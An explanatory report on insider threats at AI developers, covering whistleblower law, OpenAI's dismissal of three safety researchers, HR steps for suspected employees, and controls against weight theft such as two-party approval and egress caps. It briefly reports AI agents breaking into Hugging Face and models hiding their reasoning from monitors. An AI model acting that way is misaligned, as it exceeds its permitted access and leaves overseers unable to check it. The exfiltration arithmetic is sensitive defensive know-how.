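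Large developers must give protected employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. They need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. This exception helps keep the executive in Anna's second case from reading about her report, but it does not settle who should investigate him. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy contains no commitment to monthly updates or to a separate process for accusations against senior leaders.

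Anna would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers a report about Mark fairly well, because copying trade secrets for a rival is a crime, but it does not cover a report about a reckless but legal product launch. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is far from certain that the company has broken any law, so when the paper was written, an employee who told the government might have had no protection. SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, fills part of that gap.

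Employees may also fear that their employer will sue them for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them if they include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside AI researchers, and it does not excuse breaking into a system to get the documents.

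From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In some cases, it also protects people who go public. OpenAI's European appendix lists the main ones, such as when an authority fails to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or somebody may destroy the evidence.

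The federal bill would fit this report's subject better than any US law now in force. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any lapse that could let someone acquire the most advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An employee who warned that one engineer could copy the weights alone would be protected even if the company had broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill had not passed by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025, had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September.

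US law also gives some whistleblowers a reason to bypass their employer. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation for reporting securities violations to the SEC, but not if they report only internally. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a Justice Department pilot programme under which a whistleblower can receive part of the assets that the government seizes, but only for information it does not already have. A company that reports the crime within 120 days of an internal complaint can still qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. Both the whistleblower and the company therefore have a reason to report to the government first, so a slow internal investigation is risky for the company.

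### The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, The Standard reported. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. They believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work, while the company says it was protecting its secrets.

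Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken in July into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni was trying to persuade companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. Both men were in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal, and METR hired him to help with its investigation.

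On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

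OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies. On 9 October, after they published an open letter, the company said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

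Some of the public record supports OpenAI. Its January policy, published months before the dispute, lists as misconduct both unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for saying little. It generally keeps employment matters private, and describing exactly what someone leaked could reveal it to more people.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being the source of the story. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability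 to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive immediately. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

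OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, including that the company keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. By late October it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the dismissals could understandably cause such fear whichever account of them is true.

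In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner has said the company used the leak as a pretext after he took concerns about its security to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation.

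### Telling leak enforcement from retaliation

Most of what is public about the October dismissals fits both accounts. All three researchers had criticised AI development, which looks suspicious, but their jobs also gave them unusually close contact with outsiders, so an honest leak investigation could have reached them early. The disappearing messages are inconclusive too, because they may have contained evidence of a leak or evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

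Five rules would give an outsider more to go on:

| Rule | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Publish which outside organisations staff may talk to, about what, and on which apps | Whether the conduct broke a rule that existed at the time |
| Give written reasons for a dismissal, naming the rule, date and material | Whether the company later changed its explanation |
| Record what started the investigation and who chose its targets | Whether the suspicion came before or after the criticism |
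| Compare the penalty with earlier cases | Whether critics received harsher treatment |
| Let an independent reviewer see all the evidence | Whether the secret part of the case justifies the dismissal |

The open letter asked for the first of these, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called this a key early test of the company. Anthropic made part of such a rule in October, when it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. A researcher who described an architecture to METR would clearly have broken the rule, but one who discussed test results probably would not have. The company also needs to provide an approved app that keeps the messages, so neither side has to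 rely on memory.

Comparing penalties could be especially useful for telling retaliation from ordinary enforcement. Suppose that 40 employees had used Signal with outside researchers and OpenAI had dismissed only three of them, all prominent critics. That would suggest retaliation, unless the three had shared something much more sensitive than the others had. If OpenAI had dismissed ten, most of whom had never criticised the company, enforcement would be the better explanation. Only the company has these numbers, so someone outside it has to be able to request them.

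When a company dismisses an employee who criticised its executives, an independent reviewer could examine its reasons without publishing any secrets. The independent directors might appoint a retired judge or an outside lawyer, who should have no ties to those executives. The public would need only a short finding on whether the employee broke a written rule, whether the company had punished others for the same conduct, and whether it would probably have dismissed this person without the criticism. Employees have to trust the appointment, so the directors should make it before any dispute arises.

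Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee first has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer, which holds the records, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The law protects only some reports. The researchers' internal warnings might qualify, but their conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is neither a government agency nor an employee's superior.

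A spy might file a safety complaint to make himself harder to dismiss, so the review should never delay a pause in someone's access. But Debevoise advises companies to consider consulting lawyers before they cut off access for someone who has raised a concern, because doing so may look like retaliation. A pause on full pay, with a written reason and a date for review, would protect the files and do limited harm to an honest critic.

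## What should HR do once an employee is compromised or suspected?

HR should immediately help limit the employee's access and leave the question of blame until the facts are clearer. At first a company rarely knows whether it is dealing with a victim, an offender or a false alarm. If the employee turns out to be honest, the company can easily reverse a pause in access on full pay, but it can't take back an accusation. A thief who learns of the inquiry too soon may also destroy the evidence.

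### The order of the steps

The steps below draw on guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division, and on mistakes in the court cases described earlier.

1. Whoever receives the report or alert writes down what they know, when they learned it and from whom.
2. They check whether anyone is in danger, including from self-harm, and whether data is leaving the company at that moment.
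3. A small team from HR, security and legal meets within hours.
4. Security reduces the employee's access in proportion to the damage they could do and the strength of the evidence.
5. Security preserves logs and copies company devices before anyone questions a suspect.
6. The team decides whether to contact the police, and when.
7. HR gives the employee a contact for practical help who takes no part in the investigation.
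8. A senior manager who did not investigate the case decides on return, transfer or dismissal.

The usual order of steps changes in an emergency. If somebody's life is in danger, the team calls the police first. If a large transfer is under way, security blocks it before anyone arranges a meeting.

CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026 and added advice on hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency recommends a standing group of physical security, HR, IT, legal and privacy staff, who can combine what their departments know. CISA had already published advice on building such teams in January, which included consulting lawyers about state and federal law, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary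 Insider Threat Management Teams*.

The team for a single case should be smaller, perhaps three or four people, because each extra person could leak the employee's name or turn out to be his friend. Security can read the logs, and HR may know that the employee's parent has just died or that he is about to lose his job. The line manager can often answer a question about a project without learning why security is asking.

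The team should start from a list of what the employee can access, since the job description may be out of date. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. The team also needs to know what only this person can do. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a government network administrator who was the only person with the passwords. He refused to give them up, and his employer dismissed him, had him arrested, and was then locked out of its main network for nearly two weeks.

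The company can judge whether a restriction is proportionate by roughly comparing its cost with the expected loss from theft. Suppose an employee flagged by an alert has a 4.3 per cent chance of being compromised, as in the earlier example, and a compromised employee has a one in ten chance of stealing something during a month's inquiry. If he can copy a model that cost $78 million to train, the expected loss is 0.043 × 0.1 × $78 million, or about $335,000. Paid leave for the month might cost $30,000, so the company should remove his access to the weights even though he is probably honest. If he can reach only documents worth $200,000, the expected loss is $860 and sending him home would be excessive. Often the company can take away one dangerous permission and leave him at work.

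### Pausing access without declaring guilt

An unpaid suspension punishes someone before anyone has found that they did wrong. Paid leave avoids most of that harm if the company explains it properly. The company should tell the employee in a short written notice what it has paused, that it has reached no conclusion, whom to contact and the date for review. Colleagues need to hear only that the person is away or working on something else.

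HR should not invent a cover story for suspending a suspect's access, because staff who later discover the lie will trust the reporting channel less. A company can instead make suspensions routine. For example, it could suspend the sensitive access of 20 randomly chosen employees for two days every month while it reviews their permissions. A suspect suspended at the same time would be one of 21 people who lost access. The routine suspensions would restrict access for a total of 40 employee working days a month, which a large developer may accept for the staff who handle model weights.

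Any visible restriction can alert a guilty person. Alzabarah left the country the day after Twitter suspended him. Google made a different mistake by questioning Ding about one upload before searching his older activity. If it had searched first, the investigator would have known which of his answers were false.

While security examines the records, it can use less noticeable limits, such as lowering the limit on outbound data for a whole team or requiring a second approval for every export. Gardner and colleagues describe software that keeps a copy of any file an employee moves to removable storage, because a log of file names doesn't show what the files contained. Security should close all the suspect's accounts while the investigating team speaks to them, and collect their equipment before they leave.

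The police may want the company to leave a suspect alone for longer. In another of the CERT cases, an executive's assistant at a drinks manufacturer stole confidential documents and a product sample, and her accomplices offered the secrets to a competitor. The competitor told the authorities, and an undercover FBI investigation led to arrests. A drinks company can perhaps tolerate the risk of further theft for a few weeks, but an AI company should agree to wait only once it has removed the suspect's ability to copy the weights, because it could never get stolen copies back.

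### Three employees, one procedure

Three invented cases show how the same steps lead to different treatment. Elena reports that a stranger has her private messages about an affair and threatens to publish them unless she names the people who can approve exports of model weights. She has told the stranger nothing. Tom, the engineer with the gambling debt, reports that he has sent his caller a file. Monitoring software flags Daniel for downloading 300 documents from another team's project at two in the morning, and he denies everything.

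| Step | Elena | Tom | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Her safety and the blackmailer's deadline | What the file lets the caller do next | Whether the downloads are continuing |
| Access | Pause on the most sensitive systems, explained to her first | Pause on everything sensitive | Quiet limits, then an open pause if the records don't explain the downloads |
| Evidence | Threats, dates and account names | The file, messages and payments | Logs, project records and his company laptop |
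| Police | Her choice in most circumstances | After he has seen his own lawyer, if time allows | Before the interview, if the records suggest theft |
| Support | Counselling and help with online privacy | Debt advice and a lawyer | A contact outside the inquiry |
| Likely outcome | Return to the same job | Depends on the file | Depends on independent evidence |

Elena is the victim of a crime, and the company should treat her as one. The first conversation should cover whether she feels safe and whether she has thought of harming herself. Investigators need the wording of the demand and the accounts it came from, but they have no reason to read the messages about the affair. She should keep the threatening messages and stop replying until she has had advice. Pausing her access also gives her a truthful reason to refuse any later demand for files.

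The company can't stop the blackmailer from publishing. A counsellor can help Elena decide whether to tell her partner herself, which would remove most of his leverage over her. She can return to full access once security has checked her accounts and she feels able to refuse further demands. Her performance record should not mention the matter. If the threats continue, a temporary move at the same pay is fairer than a long absence that her colleagues will speculate about.

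Tom's case depends on which file he sent. If it was another slide deck, the published terms for self-reports would protect his job. If it was training code, the company has promised him only some credit for coming forward. Security therefore compares his account with the logs before anyone discusses discipline. If he admits to one file and the logs show twelve, he may have lost the protection. The company should also avoid using Tom to trap the caller, since only the police can run such an operation properly.

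Suppose it was a slide deck and Tom keeps his job. Martin and Mercer describe trustworthiness as combining benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Nobody doubts Tom's competence, and his confession is some evidence of good intentions, but he hid the calls for months. He can show consistency only over time, so he could regain access to ordinary documents first and to more sensitive systems after he has kept to a repayment plan, perhaps without ever handling model weights again.

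Daniel's denial is almost useless as evidence. If 99 per cent of honest employees and 95 per cent of compromised ones would deny wrongdoing, his denial lowers the chance that he is compromised only from 4.3 to 4.1 per cent. If the logs also showed that he had sent the documents to a private account, and this was 50 times as common among compromised employees as among honest ones, the chance would rise to about 68 per cent.

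Investigators should look for evidence that would clear Daniel. He may have joined a project that isn't recorded in the software, or someone else may have used his account. Gardner and colleagues recommend looking for disconfirming as well as confirming evidence, which makes investigations fairer and reduces the harm from false alarms. They also show that background facts can easily mislead. An earlier CERT study found that 30 per cent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had been arrested before, but so had 30 per cent of American adults by the age of 23, so the team would learn almost nothing about Daniel from an old arrest.

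If the evidence clears Daniel, the company should restore his access, tell him so in writing and correct the record that caused the alert. Proven theft justifies dismissal and a report to the police. If the inquiry is inconclusive, the company can limit Daniel's access to what his current work needs, but it should set a date for lifting any extra restriction unless new evidence appears. Gardner and colleagues warn against letting disruptive employees escape their record by moving between posts. That is sensible for established misconduct, but the company should not pass an unproven suspicion on to Daniel's next manager.

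### Interviews, lawyers and privacy

Elena needs a supportive conversation, while Tom and Daniel face interviews that could cost them their jobs or be used in court. The company's lawyer can question Tom, but only his own lawyer can stop the interview to speak to him in private or advise him whether to answer. HR should give Tom a list of independent lawyers before the questions begin. It should give Daniel one too, but only after security has preserved the records, so that the offer can't help him conceal anything.

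In the US, the constitutional right to silence restrains only the government, so a private employer can usually dismiss an employee who refuses to answer its questions. But if the police direct those questions, a court may treat the interview as a government interview and exclude answers given under threat of dismissal. The company should therefore keep its inquiry separate from the police investigation and decide for itself what to ask.

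American union members have the right to ask for a union representative at an interview they reasonably believe may lead to discipline, and British workers have the right to bring a colleague or a union official to a disciplinary hearing. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so a company that wants a fair process should let everyone bring a colleague unconnected with the case. It should also show the employee the main evidence, unless that would expose a source, and let them correct the interview notes.

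Closer monitoring during an inquiry needs its own limits. Gardner and colleagues want companies to follow written rules consistently, so that investigators don't act on bias or appear to. They advise against monitoring private communications with doctors and lawyers, or singling out an employee's messages because the employee made a protected disclosure. In the European Union, staff may be entitled to additional notice before an employer monitors their email. A company has no general right to search an employee's personal phone. If it asks to, the employee should be able to consult a lawyer first and offer only the relevant messages.

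### Threats to family, visas and nationality

Suppose Elena's blackmailer stops using the affair against her and instead mentions her parents, who live in the country whose government he works for. Reporting him to the police could help her or put her parents in more danger, and she knows more about that than HR does. Unless there is an immediate threat to life, the company should let her decide whether to report him after she has talked to someone with experience of governments that threaten people abroad. The company can pay for that advice and for security at her home. It should also tell her that it can do little to protect relatives in another country.

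HR should avoid calling or messaging Elena's parents, since their government may be listening. The company also has to consider how that government will interpret her loss of access. The criminal who approached the BBC's Joe Tidy disappeared after hearing that Tidy was locked out, but a government may be more patient, or may punish the family if it thinks Elena has refused. If the company moves several people in a real reorganisation, she can truthfully explain the change without revealing her report.

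If the employee is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, dismissal normally leaves her up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Unpaid suspension can also create legal problems, because employers must generally keep paying H-1B workers they have taken off work. Paid leave lets HR finish the inquiry before doing anything that could end her right to stay. She should have her own immigration lawyer, and no manager should mention her visa to pressure her into cooperating.

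The same evidence should lead to the same treatment whatever the employee's nationality. Before restricting someone, the team can replace the foreign country in the file with another state or a domestic rival and ask whether it would still act. It would still act on a call from a known intelligence officer, but not on a visit to a grandmother. Export rules may separately limit what some foreign employees can see, and the company should record those limits as a licensing matter, not as suspicion. Once a year, someone outside security should compare how often the company investigates employees of different nationalities, how long their pauses last and how many it clears. If the company pauses foreign-born staff three times as often but finds wrongdoing no more often in their cases than in others, it is probably reacting to nationality.

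### When an employee leaves

Most people who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days of resigning, according to Dawn Cappelli of CERT in Dark Reading's *10 Best Ways to Stop Insider Attacks*. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity before and after a departure, and 90 days if the data exists.

The pattern is plausible, but CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents includes only insiders whom a court convicted or found liable. Employers look hardest at people who are leaving, so they will catch more thieves then. The pattern also fits people who take files to their next job better than compromised employees. Cappelli made an exception for fraud, which can continue as long as it brings in money, and an employee who sells files to an outsider has the same reason to stay. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he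 resigned. Even a 90-day review would have missed it, though it would have covered the December upload that Google had already noticed. For staff who could access weights or major research, a company should search the whole period for which it has logs.

The notice period is risky even when the employer is paying attention. Gardner and colleagues describe a senior scientist at a chemical company who emailed a confidential procedure to his new employer in the month after announcing his resignation. His company examined his laptop in a routine check and returned it. Early the next morning, he copied more than 500 documents from it. An AI company should end employees' access to weights and unreleased research on the day they resign, even if they stay for a month to hand over other work.

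Dismissals need more preparation. CISA's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separation* (2024) covers how to judge the risk of a particular case, tell the employee, remove access and stay alert afterwards, with separate advice on remote workers. Someone working from home can't hand over a laptop at the meeting, so security has to lock it remotely and arrange its collection. The company should also secure copies of important work before it delivers bad news. One engineer in the CERT guide learned that her agency planned to demote her and cut her pay. She deleted the only known copy of a safety system's source code from her laptop, kept an encrypted copy at home and then resigned. She didn't hand over the key for nine months.

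A simpler failure is leaving a former employee's accounts open. A dismissed IT director used his old administrator account about a month later to delete some 1,000 files. A systems administrator who had resigned still had a working email account six months later, and used it to write to 5,600 of his former employer's customers about a security flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and the company soon went out of business. Gardner and colleagues recommend a checklist that states who must complete each task, who verifies it and the deadline. For people with wide access, the checklist includes changing every shared password they knew. The employer should tell colleagues that the person has left and should no longer receive confidential information, but not why.

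Employees who leave still remember the research, even if HR completes every step of the exit checklist. They may be attractive targets for people trying to obtain that knowledge, especially if they are short of money or angry about how they left. A respectful exit, a reminder of which secrets they must keep and continued access to counselling for a few months may reduce that risk. They should also be able to keep using the reporting channel, with a named contact who will respond if they report, for example, that a stranger has offered them a generous fee for an hour's call about their old job.

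### Does support prevent harm?

The evidence that support and early intervention prevent insider harm is encouraging but limited. The CERT survey that linked organisational support with less misbehaviour had 23 responses, from members of a group that shares information about insider threats. People who run insider risk programmes may not know how supported their colleagues feel. The survey also does not show what happens when a company intervenes to help one troubled person.

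CERT researchers also rated three incidents from media reports and books. Perceived support was poor in all three, engagement with the job in two, and relations with colleagues in one. The raters knew how each case ended, which could have affected how they judged the employer, and they had no loyal employees for comparison. Gardner and colleagues accept that so few cases don't support general conclusions.

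A better test would be difficult to run. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is compromised each year and good support halves the rate. Researchers would need to follow about 47,000 employees with the support and 47,000 without it for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to discover every compromised employee in both groups. No single AI developer could run a study like this.

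Counselling, debt advice and decent treatment are still worth providing, because they help honest employees and cost little compared with a stolen model. But a company can't rely on them enough to loosen access controls. Suspicious approaches from strangers are more common than actual compromises, so the company could learn from how quickly employees report them. If employees who have been offered support report approaches within days, while others wait for months, that is some evidence that support brings problems to light while they are still small.

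## How can one employee be prevented from stealing a model?

A company can make it very hard for one employee to steal a model by setting up its systems so that nobody can read the weights on their own, run unapproved code on them, or send data out fast enough to steal them. Each of these measures stops only some insiders, so a company needs several. They also protect staff, because an engineer who cannot copy the weights has much less to offer a blackmailer.

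### Where the weights are and who can reach them

A large model is rarely in only one place. During training, its weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software regularly saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Later the company copies the finished weights to the machines that researchers, other staff and customers use. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect them. The people who could reach the weights in each one differ between companies, but a typical arrangement might look like this:

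| Environment | Why the weights are there | Who might reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips adjust the weights and save checkpoints | Training engineers, system administrators, data-centre technicians |
| Research | Staff retrain the model or study how it works inside | Researchers and the people who maintain their tools |
| Internal use | Employees put questions and tasks to the model | Administrators of the servers |
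| Public service | Customers do the same | Administrators and the cloud provider's staff |
| Another organisation's premises | A customer runs its own copy | That customer's administrators and technicians |

An employee who uses the model needs only its answers, and a technician who replaces a broken disk needs to handle the machine but not open its files. The company also has to protect every copy equally well, because if a researcher leaves a spare copy on a poorly protected server, a thief will take that one.

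### Fewer people, for less time

The most direct measure is to reduce the number of people with access. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees assumed a 2 per cent doubt about each. If each person instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance that at least two are compromised is that figure minus the chance of exactly one, which is *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

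| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

Cutting the group from 100 people to ten makes it about ten times less likely to include a compromised person and about 100 times less likely to include two, because the number of possible pairs falls from 4,950 to 45.

RAND suggests three limits on access to the weights for a system at SL3, the lowest of its security levels that covers insiders. No more than 100 people could run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts what comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

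Limiting access to a smaller group keeps out the bribed support contractor and the engineer who works on something else. It doesn't stop a compromised person who stays in the group, and it makes each remaining member a more valuable target. This is why Elena's blackmailer, in the invented case above, wanted the names of people who could approve exports of weights.

Least privilege also limits what each person who still has access can do. An engineer who restarts failed training runs may need to move a checkpoint between two approved machines, but not to open it or send it anywhere else. Permissions should also expire when the task ends. Suppose 60 people each need the weights for two weeks of the year. Permanent permissions would give all 60 access every day, whereas expiring permissions would give access to an average of 2.3 people on any given day.

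Expiring permissions stop an insider who becomes disloyal after his project ends, and they limit what an outsider can do with an old account. But a patient insider can wait until he is next given access. He can also invent a reason to need it, so somebody has to check the reasons people give.

If no one is responsible for a company's access policy, the company could grant a series of exceptions that each look reasonable and end up with far more people having access than anyone intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI developers publish about their internal controls with what a complete system of control would need. The public documents described access controls in some detail but did not name anyone responsible for the access policy, though developers may have such a person and not say so.

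### Central storage

A company can't control access to copies it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND recommends that the company keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and search its network for stray copies. At SL3, the company would keep them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers could not make new copies themselves. If the company needed another copy, for example to open a new data centre, several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve that specific copy.

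Storing all copies of a model centrally prevents an engineer from finding a forgotten checkpoint on a shared drive and stealing it. It also makes the other measures possible, since a company can only monitor or restrict access to places it has identified. However, the administrator of the central store may still be able to read everything in it.

RAND proposes letting people use the weights without reading them. Even authorised staff would send requests to software that returns only the results. Such software is harder to design than it sounds, because even a function that returns a single weight would reveal the whole model to someone who called it enough times.

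### Two-party authorisation

If two-party authorisation means a thief needs a compromised accomplice, the right-hand column of the table above gives the risk. For a group of ten, the risk falls from about one in 100 to about one in 22,000.

That figure assumes that approvals are independent, and in an office they often aren't. Suppose one in five people approves whatever appears on their screen. If the approver is chosen at random, the risk in the group of ten rises to about 0.2 per cent, some 45 times the figure in the table. If the thief can choose the approver, he needs only one such person among his nine colleagues. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent, and after a year of working with them he probably knows who it is. The second approval then removes only about an eighth of the original 1 per cent risk.

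Friendship and rank weaken the rule too. A junior engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from the manager who decides her promotion. A recruiter who already controls one employee can ask him which colleague is in debt, so the second recruitment may be easier than the first. A plausible request, such as one to copy the model to a data centre that really is about to open, can also deceive an honest, careful approver.

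Several inexpensive measures can make it harder to get an improper request approved. Software can pick the approver at random from outside the requester's team and reporting line. It can also show the approver a plain description of what will be moved, how much and where, instead of a line of code. The security team can occasionally submit a request that nobody should approve and talk to whoever approves it. NIST suggests rotating the duty of approving requests to make collusion harder, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft SL5 standard. The company should also keep the number of requests low, because someone who has to approve 60 a day will stop reading them.

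The rule requiring a second person's approval has to be enforced by a technical barrier. RAND warns against any way around it, such as an emergency override or a route to the files that avoids the normal tools. One strong way to enforce it is to split a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither part unlocks anything alone. Administrators also need a second person's approval to change the approval system itself.

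Two colluding insiders can still defeat the rule, and so can an outsider who takes over both employees' computers. To address the second problem, RAND suggests that at SL4, changes to the software controlling access to the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours. Without this delay, an attacker could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

### Approved and signed code

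An approval rule works only if the system enforces it. An engineer who can run any program on the machines that hold the weights could write one that copies them without approval.

An allowlist names the programs that may run and blocks everything else. Signing lets the machine check that nobody has changed a program since it was approved. An engineer writes the code, other people review and test it, and the company adds a cryptographic signature. The machine runs only code with a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive coding, where a researcher types commands and sees the results at once, on the systems closest to the weights.

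These controls stop an engineer who brings his own copying tool, and malicious software that an outsider has put on an honest engineer's laptop. They don't stop a thief who hides the copying inside a long, useful-looking program that the reviewers approve. Thiergart and colleagues also describe "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out by combining several permitted operations that are each safe alone. Possible defences are to have the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or to join operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole.

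Reviewing everything is a large job because AI software uses a lot of code written by outsiders. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass the strict review it proposes for SL4. A company would have to put a lot of work into securing them or build its own.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit relies on the size of the weights. It can stop a theft even if the thief has access, a careless approver and a program that nobody questioned, because he still has to get the data out. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it depends on the permitted rate:

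| Permitted rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | About 285 years |

At the first rate, a thief could start on Friday evening and finish before anyone returned on Monday. At the second, the security team would have three months to notice. The third rate comes from RAND's example of a server where researchers may run any code, provided that almost no data leaves it.

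The thief may not need the full terabyte. A model often works reasonably well with each weight stored in four bits, so the thief could discard three-quarters of the data from a model that uses 16 bits per weight. Some models consist of partly separate sections, and RAND notes that even a portion, perhaps a quarter, might have dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink one terabyte to about 63 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to send at 1 megabit a second. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size.

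The company also has to limit how much data can leave through all accounts combined. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might be allowed to remove one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need more than five years to remove 63 gigabytes, but an outsider who controlled all 50 accounts would need about five weeks. At SL4, RAND proposes capping the total across all connections, for example at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Hardware would enforce the cap, perhaps through cables that can't carry more, because an administrator could change a software setting.

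Output limits suit some systems much better than others. A public service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out a terabyte of ordinary answers in less than three days, so a cap low enough to prevent theft would also shut down the service. The experts RAND consulted debated output limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would do little harm to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said the harm would be severe. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a training cluster rarely needs to send much data out, whereas a public service does so all day.

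Anthropic has publicly adopted the two measures that matter most here. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced two-party authorisation for access to weights and what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. Those safeguards still did not cover sophisticated insiders. Carlucci and colleagues include both measures in their model of a typical leading developer, but they warn that their list combines published controls with their own assumptions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how low the bandwidth limits are or how many developers have them.

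A company can test whether its controls would stop an employee from stealing the weights. RAND suggests running software alongside the weights to keep trying to contact the internet, and asking a team to search for overlooked ways to get the weights out. The testers should include people with ordinary employee accounts, since an insider would start with that access.

A network limit does not stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so the company also has to control devices and storage media. At SL5, RAND would allow no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by any route, including paper. At that rate, a full copy of a one-terabyte model could still leave in 20 months. The limit suits much larger models better, and a company would have to adjust it to the size of its own model.

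### Why research ideas and code need different protection

Egress limits do almost nothing to protect small assets. A 100-kilobyte file of source code takes less than a second to send at 1 megabit a second. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, it takes only 15 minutes. Ding took more than 1,000 files from Google. If they averaged one megabyte, he could have sent them all at 1 megabit a second in a little over two hours.

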